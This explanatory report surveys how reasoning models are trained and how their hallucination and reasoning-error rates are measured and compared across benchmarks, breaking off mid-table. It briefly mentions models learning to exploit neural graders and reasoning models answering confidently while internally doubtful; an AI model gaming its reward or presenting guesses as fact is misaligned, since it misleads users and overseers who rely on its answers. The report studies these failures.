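# Hallucination and reasoning errors in AI reasoning models: how often they occur and what kinds there are

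## What is a reasoning model, and how are its errors measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (roughly a short word or part of one) at a time, picking each to fit what came before. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A standard model answers without such a long series of steps. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, and most leading developers now sell such models.

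Reasoning models do much better than standard ones in mathematics, programming and science, but they still make mistakes. They present falsehoods as fact (which researchers call hallucination), draw conclusions that do not follow, and give wrong answers. Published error rates range from a few per cent to well over half. Some of that spread comes from real differences between models, and a good deal comes from what the evaluators chose to count.

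### From next-word training to long working

Development starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of writing. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. It produces a base model that can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then refine the base model. This can include fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For reasoning models, the rewards come mainly from tasks with checkable answers, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known solution or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests.

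*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such procedure in detail. DeepSeek had a base model write 16 attempts at each question. A simple program checked each final answer and rewarded correct ones, and a second reward of equal weight went to attempts that kept their working inside the required markers. Neither reward depended on whether the working was sound. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to assign these rewards because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders. The reward for correct answers is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. The alternative is a process reward, which scores each step separately, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains.

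The training process scores each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the average of the 16 rewards, and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose 4 attempts are right and earn 1, while 12 are wrong and earn 0 (leaving the formatting reward aside). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like that of the right attempts, including any that reached the right answer through a mistake, because those also score about +1.73.

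During this training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and start over without having been shown examples of either. But it also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, so DeepSeek trained the model it eventually released on a few thousand worked examples before applying reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination the dominant recipe.

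Researchers disagree about how much ability reinforcement learning adds. A survey by Hu and colleagues describes experiments in which the base model matches the trained model once it has enough attempts at each problem. This suggests that training mostly helps the model find on its first try solutions it could already find occasionally. In other experiments in the survey, the trained model found solutions that the base model never produced. To reconcile these results, Hu and colleagues tentatively propose that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do when earlier fine-tuning has supplied the basic skills.

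Wang and colleagues see no obvious structural difference between reasoning models and the chat models that preceded them. Users could already get a standard model to write a chain of thought by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. A reasoning model writes one without being asked, and it is usually much longer. Its length depends partly on the thinking budget, which is the amount of text a model may write, or is set to write, before answering. Developers often offer this as an "effort" setting.

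*International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a model without reasoning and a reasoning model on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and rationalized each line of the riddle to fit. The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly settling on the coffee bean. Its working also included the false claim that a candle gets ground down as it burns, but this did not make its answer wrong.

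### False statements, invalid steps and wrong answers

The harmless remark about the candle shows why it helps to separate several kinds of error. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, reviewed how researchers grade chains of thought. They distinguished, among other things, whether a step is factually true to the information supplied, whether it follows from earlier steps, and whether it helps to reach the correct answer. A model can fail on any one of these alone. A model might be asked, for instance, how old Albert Einstein was at the end of 1950. He was born in March 1879 and died in April 1955, so the answer is 71.

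| Working | Final answer | The only fault |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein, who died in 1965, was born in 1879. 1950 − 1879 = 71. | 71 | A false statement: the year of death is wrong, though nothing depends on it |
| Einstein died in 1955. It follows that he was 71 at the end of 1950. | 71 | An invalid step: both sentences are true, but a year of death does not fix an age |
| Einstein was born in 1879 and died in 1955. 1955 − 1879 = 76. | 76 | A wrong final answer: the working is true and valid, but it gives his age at death |

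*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) found mismatches between reasoning and final answers in real chains of thought. Human annotators checked 2,044 steps in 437 chains, all of them answering questions about supplied passages. Of the chains with at least one step that the passage did not support, 49.5% still reached the correct answer, while some chains with no such step reached a wrong one. The researchers deliberately picked chains on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the 49.5% does not estimate the rate in everyday use. Even so, the result shows that testing only final answers can miss a great deal of faulty reasoning, and that counting faulty steps can overstate how many answers are wrong.

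A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, but an unsupported statement can still be true. For example, a model summarising a contract might add a true fact about the company that is not in the contract. *GRACE* would count that statement as an error, while a general knowledge test would accept it. Definitions also vary between papers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) limits the term to plausible but false statements, while Wang and colleagues include answers that are inconsistent with the input. Lee and Hockenmaier found that many authors also count nonsensical steps, which others would classify as reasoning errors. Two papers can therefore both report hallucinations in the same chain of thought but be referring to different sentences.

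### Two hallucination rates

Most of the headline figures come from tests of short factual questions, each with one correct answer. A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. The abstention rate is the number of abstentions divided by the number of questions. Two different quantities then go by the name of hallucination rate:

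- **Over all questions:** wrong answers ÷ all questions.
- **Over questions the model did not get right:** wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

OpenAI uses the all-questions version. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses the version that leaves out correct answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, and the test's current page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps the same formula. The test also has an overall index, now called the Net Score. It is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100.

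Consider two invented models, each facing the same 100 questions, with no partly correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 60 / 24 / 16 | 45 / 5 / 50 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| Abstention rate | 16% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate, all questions | 24% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate, questions not right | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% | 5 ÷ 55 ≈ 9% |
| Net Score | 36 | 40 |

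A is much more accurate, but B does better on both hallucination rates and has a slightly higher Net Score. The Net Score ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and no single penalty suits every user. The Net Score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, the same amount that a correct answer earns. If the penalty were less than about 0.79 of a point, A would come out ahead. If it were three points, as it might be in a hospital, A would score −12 and B would score 30.

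The choice of metric also determines when guessing raises a model's expected score. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right. Under the Net Score, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which beats abstaining only when *p* is above one half. Under plain accuracy, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score, which matters for training models as well as testing them. But a model that abstained from every question would get a Net Score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

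The two hallucination rates can also rank models in opposite orders. If model C gets 90 questions right, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 2, its rate over all questions is 8%, a third of A's. Its rate over the questions it did not get right is 80%, well above A's 60%. C gives fewer false answers than A overall, but it is more likely to give one when it lacks the right answer. The all-questions rate is useful for estimating how many false answers to expect on a set of questions like the test, and the AA-Omniscience rate for estimating how often a model will give a false answer when it doesn't have the right one.

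OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The AA-Omniscience formula, which divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, would give hallucination rates of about 99% for the older model and 33% for the newer one.

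Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, has a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort and the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test. This does not mean that 59% of its answers were false. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer. That description is reasonable but slightly overstates what the rate measures, because a count of wrong answers cannot distinguish a guess from a fact that the model learned incorrectly.

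### What else moves a score

How often a model errs depends a great deal on whether it can search the web, and also on its instructions. AA-Omniscience gives models no documents or search tool, so it measures what they can recall unaided. A chatbot that looks things up may do better or worse than its AA-Omniscience score. For this benchmark, Jackson and colleagues also told every model to answer only if confident and otherwise to abstain, an instruction most people don't include when they type a question.

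The thinking budget can change a model's results, so Artificial Analysis lists the same model separately at different effort settings. Budgets also complicate comparisons between reasoning models and standard ones. In its general testing rules, Artificial Analysis caps standard models at 16,384 tokens of output but allows reasoning models as much as their developers permit. A cap that is too low can understate a model's ability. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's performance and the length of its reasoning both jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training.

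The measured error rate also depends on the grader, which is usually another language model. The reference answer to one AA-Omniscience question, on the heating value of coal coke, is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" is graded partly correct, so it is not counted in the numerator of the hallucination rate. A stricter grader would mark it wrong, which would raise the rate. Jackson and colleagues chose a Google model as the grader because it agreed with human graders better than the other models they tried, but the current version of the test uses an OpenAI model. Judging reasoning steps is harder than judging short answers. In *GRACE*, three automatic judges agreed unanimously on whether a step was supported for only 79.2% of steps, and their rate of unanimous agreement on the kind of error was 62.1%.

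A model may also have been trained on the test questions. This problem, called data contamination, inflates accuracy without any gain in knowledge. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published from the original set, then published a new sample and kept the rest private. At the launch in October 2026, the average gap in Net Score between public and private questions was only 0.2 points across 86 models. If models start to do noticeably better on the public questions, contamination will be the obvious explanation.

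Finally, test designers often choose questions because models fail them. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard, and version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' Net Scores fell as a result, though the models had not changed. Removing 20 questions that model A got right would raise its hallucination rate over all questions from 24% to 30%, but its rate over the questions it did not get right would stay at 60%. AA-Omniscience uses the second rate, which is less affected by such removals, but neither rate estimates how often a model misleads people who ask it ordinary questions.

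## How often do current reasoning models state falsehoods?

Measured rates range from about 1% to more than 80%, depending more on the task than on the model. Reasoning models seldom get facts wrong when they write at length about a well-documented subject, but they do so far more often when they answer obscure questions. They also often cite sources that do not support what they write.

### Recalling obscure facts without the web

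The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, whose version 1.1 appeared in October 2026. Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues drew the original questions from academic and industry sources. Each model gets one attempt at each question, with no web search. The rates below are wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not fully correct.

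| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Date (2026) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 17 November | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Maximum | Current leaderboard | about 57% (calculated) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 17 November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 28 October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 28 October | 11% |
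| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Medium | Current leaderboard | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | Current leaderboard | 4% |

The two OpenAI figures come from the Artificial Analysis article on the GPT-6.2 models, and the October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports the same increase, from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon.

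The figure for Fable 5.2 is calculated from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which lists an accuracy of 79% and a Net Score (right minus wrong) of 67. This means about 12% of the model's answers were wrong and another 9% were partly correct or abstentions, so wrong answers made up 57% (12/21) of the responses that weren't fully correct. Artificial Analysis rounds both published figures, so the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%, and the order of Fable 5.2 and the two GPT-6.2 models is uncertain.

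Carbon appears twice because its rate depends on the effort setting. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, presented 4.2% as the share of factual questions on which Carbon hallucinates. That number matches the leaderboard's 4% for medium effort, but the leaderboard's rate covers only the questions a model did not get right. Voss also writes that Carbon belongs to a group of models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, it failed to get at most 55% of them right, and at medium effort it gave a false answer to at most about 2.3% of all the questions (4.2% of 55%). Voss seems to have made the same mistake with xAI's Grok 4.2, writing that it hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions. An earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists a 22% rate for a version of Grok 4.20, but again only among the questions it did not get right.

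The two models at the top of the table are also the most accurate on the test, with Fable 5.2 first and Astra second. Out of 1,000 questions, Fable 5.2 would get about 790 right and 120 wrong. Carbon at medium effort would get at most 23 wrong, but also fewer right. Someone might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2 if they can check the answers, or Carbon if they are going to act on them unchecked.

A model's hallucination rate can even rise when it learns something. If Fable 5.2 learned the correct answers to 50 of the roughly 90 questions that it now declines or gets partly right, it would still give 120 wrong answers, but the number of questions it did not get right would fall to 160. Its rate would therefore rise from 57% to 75%. A very knowledgeable model's rate is high partly because the denominator is small.

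A low rate can be just as misleading. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the lowest rate on the current leaderboard after the two Gemini models, at 8%. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Models of that size can store little of the knowledge the test covers, and they get low rates by declining to answer most questions they don't know the answer to.

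Google's recent models show that a model can know a lot and still rarely guess. Carbon, then available only to selected users, had the best AA-Omniscience result of any model when Artificial Analysis tested it at high effort in October, before Fable 5.2 came out. Argon, at its highest effort setting, matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broader index of abilities, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

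### How the rates have changed since 2025

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first because it guessed less than its rivals, although the OpenAI and xAI models behind it had higher accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* notes that only four of the 40 models tested had a positive score. Fable 5.2 now has 67 points, on a version of the test that lowered most models' scores.

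Hallucination rates have moved less uniformly. The table uses the same formula as the previous one, and again no model could search the web.

| Developer | Late 2025 (version 1) | First half of 2026 (version 1) | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: about 50% | Argon: 4%; Carbon (high): 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 81% | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Anthropic | | Opus 4.8: 36%; Fable 5: 48% | Opus 5.5: 50%; Fable 5.2: about 57% |
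| xAI | Grok 4: 64% | Grok 4.20: 17% to 22% | |
| DeepSeek | | V4 Pro: 94% | |
| Z.ai | | GLM-5.2: 28% | |

The late 2025 figures come from The Decoder. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is calculated from the 38-percentage-point drop reported in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Most of the other figures in the middle column come from arrowtsx.dev's blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (June 2026), which takes them from the Artificial Analysis website and doesn't give effort settings.

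Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Removing easy questions has little effect on this rate, but version 1.1 also adds new questions and corrects old ones that were ambiguous or had errors. Previously, a correct answer to a question with a faulty answer key would have counted as a hallucination.

Changes to the test are very unlikely to explain Google's fall from 88% to 4%, especially since its figure had already fallen to about 50% while version 1 was still in use. OpenAI's fall from 86% to 59% is probably also mostly real. New questions, different effort settings and rounding could together explain the apparent nine-point rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2.

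The share of questions answered wrongly has fallen more since the spring than the hallucination rates suggest. The most accurate model then was GPT-5.5, which answered 57% of questions correctly at its "xhigh" setting. If its 86% hallucination rate applies to that setting, it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. Fable 5.2 answers about 12% wrongly, on a harder set of questions.

The blog post's author reads the June figures differently, concluding that very large models never learned to say "I don't know". GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), less than half as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a far lower hallucination rate. But the two models come from different companies with different training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. The author's experiment was a single programming question, which GLM-5.2 recognised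 as impossible and V4 Pro tried to answer. When researchers compared models of different sizes from the same developer, on a test that requires sources, the larger ones did better.

### Answers that have to cite their sources

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison as part of a test closer to professional use. The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question asks whether a court should admit testimony that, the night before the crime, the accused had talked of visiting his mother in a distant city. After the tested model answers, a second language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

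For law, research and medicine, an automatic judge picks out individual claims and looks up the source cited for each, and it can open the full text, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. A true statement with a bad citation also fails, so the rate measures unsupported claims rather than only false ones. For programming, the rate is the share of responses that contain at least one invented software package, function or similar item.

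The table shows the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search, at their default effort settings. Both date from late 2025, so they are a year older than the models at the top of AA-Omniscience.

| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
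| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Fan and colleagues also average the results over the four subjects. With web search, the average falls from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2. These averages mix shares of claims with shares of responses, so the separate columns are more informative. Search helped a great deal in research and medicine, where models without it failed on about three quarters of claims or more. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 in law and did not improve Opus 4.5's results in programming.

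On the research questions, web search removed most invented references, the best-known form of hallucination. The share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a source that did not exist or did not match its description fell from 28.1% without search to 6.4% with it. For Opus 4.5, the share fell from 38.6% to 7.0%.

Subtracting those figures from the totals in the table gives the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them. For Opus 4.5, this share fell by about half, from about 45% of all claims to about 23%. For GPT-5.2, it hardly changed, from about 47% to 46%, even though the model cited real papers more reliably than before.

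Fan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. GPT-5.2 tended to cite research papers, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia-style pages, which it could read. Some of Opus 4.5's advantage may therefore come from choosing easier sources. A model that could open the papers might do much better.

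The judge also makes mistakes. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten responses about research. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether a reference was genuine and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. On whether references supported claims, the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Differences of two or three points in the table therefore mean little, but judging errors of this size cannot account for rates of 30% or 50%.

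In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, because the model's input includes its earlier answers and it builds on them. In programming, the rates fell, because conversations usually began with a broad request and narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

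Larger models did better within both families. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full-size GPT-5, and Anthropic's three sizes of Claude 4.5 followed the same order. This comparison counts against the blog post's argument about size, although larger models may also differ in their training.

### Why OpenAI's own figures are so much lower

According to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, its report on the model's safety and performance, gives a hallucination rate of around 1% on a test called LongFact, without web access. HalluHard also tested GPT-5, as the following results for the GPT-5 family show, so greater reliability does not explain the eightyfold difference between the two tests' rates.

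| Test | Model | Web search | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | GPT-5 family | No | False claims ÷ all claims in long answers | about 1% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking | Yes | Questions not answered correctly ÷ all questions | 4.9% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | No | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 26% |
| HalluHard, programming | GPT-5-thinking | No | Responses with an invented item ÷ all responses | 41.2% |
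| HalluHard, law | GPT-5-thinking | No | Unsupported claims ÷ claims checked | 46.9% |
| HalluHard, research | GPT-5-thinking | No | Unsupported claims ÷ claims checked | 87.3% |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of subject. LongFact tests long answers on topics that the web covers extensively, so the main facts will have appeared many times in a model's training data. Fan and colleagues based half of their research questions on papers with only 5 to 30 citations. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA are weighted towards questions that models tend to fail.

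Hallucination rates also depend on what the denominator includes. A long answer about a famous person contains many easy facts, such as a nationality or a profession, and each one counts as a correct claim, which lowers the error rate per claim. AA-Omniscience excludes correct answers from its hallucination rate. Even at an error rate of 1% per claim, an answer with 30 claims would have a 26% chance of containing at least one error if errors fell at random. Errors probably cluster in the harder answers, which would make the chance lower for a typical answer.

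LongFact also requires less evidence than HalluHard. A claim passes if a web search finds support for it, whereas HalluHard also requires the model to name a genuine source. The usual automatic grader for LongFact reads only short search-result snippets. Fan and colleagues point out that a snippet may omit the passage that supports a true claim or seem to confirm a false one. On their sample, that grader agreed with the human annotators on 81.8% of decisions about content, somewhat less often than their own judge did.

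GPT-5-thinking answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly with web access, which suggests how much a search tool can help with such questions. The other 4.9% includes any questions the model declined to answer, so the share of false answers may be lower. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of the test's questions or answers are faulty, which leaves little room for improvement.

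None of these tests uses a random sample of the questions people ask. The LongFact and SimpleQA results are probably the better guide for everyday questions about familiar subjects, particularly if the model can search. Error rates are likely to be closer to HalluHard's for questions about little-cited papers and for the footnotes a model provides.

### The kinds of falsehood, and which are most common

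Researchers commonly classify hallucinations by the source a statement should be based on. A summary that adds to or changes the facts in a user's document is an in-context hallucination, while a false statement made when the model has only its training to draw from is an in-parameter hallucination. HalluHard excludes reasoning errors such as 1 + 1 = 3, which Fan and colleagues consider a different kind of failure.

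In-context hallucination is the rarer of the two kinds in simple tasks. Voss cites Vectara's summarisation leaderboard, which in July 2026 listed hallucination rates of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model. The older model's better result suggests that keeping to a document is a separate skill from knowing facts. Fan and colleagues argue that such tests partly measure whether a model follows the instruction to use only the supplied text.

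When models have to cite sources, their most common failure is citing a real source that does not support the claim. On the research questions, this accounted for more than half of all failures without web search, and between three quarters and nine tenths with it. It is also harder to notice than an invented reference, because the reader has to read the source rather than just search to see whether it exists.

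Programming errors have a similar pattern. A model may tell the user to install a package that does not exist, import something that a real package does not contain, call a function that does not exist, or give a real function an option it does not accept. Fan and colleagues found that faulty function calls outnumbered the installation and import errors. They suggest that the names of packages and papers appear all over the web, while what a function accepts or what a paper found often appears only in the full source. If so, models would learn the names much better than the details.

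In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues tested whether models make things up more often about imaginary things or obscure ones. Their 350 short questions included some about invented artworks and papers and others, worded the same way, about real but little-known ones, such as a painting in a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often when the item was imaginary and gave more false answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues think an invented title is easy to recognise as unknown because it is absent from the training data, while a little-known work appears there just enough to prompt a guess.

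This may partly explain why the most knowledgeable models on AA-Omniscience guess so often. A model trained on a little text about almost everything will rarely get a question that looks completely unfamiliar. But Carbon's 11% suggests that developers can train a model to decline questions it would otherwise guess at, without losing much of its knowledge.

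## Does training in reasoning, or longer thinking, increase hallucination?

Training in reasoning and longer thinking can each increase or reduce hallucination. Training that rewards only correct answers tends to make a model answer questions it should decline. Longer thinking often has the same effect on questions about obscure facts. But when a model can work out the answer from material it has been given, thinking usually reduces false statements, sometimes greatly.

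### The result that raised the question

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* compared them with the older o1 on PersonQA, an in-house set of questions on public facts about people. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the accuracy and hallucination rates shown here. If both rates are shares of all questions, the last column is the share the model did not answer.

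| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

On that reading, o3 answered 92 of every 100 questions and o1 answered 63. o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. o4-mini got fewer questions right than o1 but answered more of them, so it also got more wrong. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI attributed this to o4-mini's size, because smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

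These figures cannot show that reasoning training causes hallucination, because o1 was also a reasoning model. Willison noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test, and he was unsure that the change deserved dozens of headlines. The change prompted researchers to compare reasoning models with standard ones.

### Models before and after reasoning training

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six reasoning models with standard models from the same families. Two of the six, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on chains of thought written by R1, a procedure called distillation.

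Li and Ng used three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. In both, another language model judges whether each answer is truthful. In HaluEval, the model being tested picks the correct answer to a question from two candidates. They report that hallucination rose sharply on all three. For example, the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 6.9% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 36.7% for its standard counterpart.

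Some of these scores are too low to measure knowledge alone. Random guessing would score 50% on HaluEval, but the same distilled model scored 11.6%. Either it systematically preferred the false answer or, more likely, it often failed to give a usable one. Li and Ng also found a counterexample. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than the company's standard model GPT-4o on all three tests (62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA).

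Li and Ng then examined by hand 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek's standard model V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. The most common problem was a mistake in the reasoning. The second most common was sound reasoning followed by a final answer that contradicted it, and the third was that R1 found material leading to the right answer but kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. The sample contains only questions on which R1 did worse, so it doesn't measure how many of V3's errors R1 corrected.

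Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that whether reasoning models hallucinate more depends on how they were trained. They compared 12 pairs of standard and reasoning models on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA and 17,944 from TriviaQA, an easier trivia test, without giving the models any documents. The table shows the change in accuracy from the standard to the reasoning model, in percentage points.

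| Reasoning training | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models trained with the complete recipe improved on both tests, while every model trained with only fine-tuning lost accuracy on average across the two. Part of the loss in the incomplete recipes came from chains of thought that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so the model gave no answer.

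Yao and colleagues use accuracy to measure hallucination, but a model can become more accurate and still make more false statements, as o3 did on PersonQA. This distinction matters most for V3 and R1, because both papers tested that pair and reached opposite conclusions. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Tested by | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Yao and colleagues | 23.8% | 28.5% |
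| TriviaQA | Yao and colleagues | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Li and Ng | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HalluQA | Li and Ng | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| HaluEval | Li and Ng | 70.6% | 51.8% |

Since the models are the same, the results must differ because of the tests and how the researchers ran them. R1 may attempt more questions, which would raise its accuracy on SimpleQA, where an abstention earns nothing, and lower its score on TruthfulQA, where a refusal counts as truthful. That would not explain the large fall on HaluEval, which offers no way to abstain.

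Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each question ten times and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.146 to 0.12 for a model with the complete training recipe, and widened for the three models with incomplete ones. They argue that incomplete training erases the model's internal information about uncertainty. Their evidence for this is weak, because nine of the ten figures they give are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies.

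The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that such comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the training data, the rewards and the optimisation method all change together. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they used released models and did not control the training. The survey proposes starting several training runs from one base model and varying only the reward.

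### Unanswerable questions, imaginary things and missing tools

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no definite answer. It draws more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg/kg. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. The researchers created more by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

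Two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of Llama 70B distilled from R1, abstained less often on questions that called for it than the standard models they were built from (Qwen2.5-32B in the case of s1.1). Abstention was 24% lower on average, and it fell even in mathematics, where reasoning training had made the models more accurate on answerable problems. The reasoning models often invented information that the questions left out. They expressed more doubt in their chains of thought than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain when it isn't.

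Both reasoning models were fine-tuned on long chains of thought without reinforcement learning afterwards, the same incomplete training that did badly in Yao and colleagues' comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined reinforcement learning more directly, using versions of the open model Tülu 3 that its developers had published from each stage of training. Abstention improved in most scenarios during fine-tuning and then during training on preferred responses, but fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Tülu 3 does not write the very long chains of thought typical of reasoning models, so the reward seems the more likely cause of the drop.

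In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that do not exist. They built 62,411 plausible names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Octave of Florian", and kept only those absent from a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They counted any response that did not abstain as a hallucination. The table gives rates on a sample of the invented terms.

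| Model | Asked if it exists | Asked what it means | Asked about a place |
|---|---|---|---|
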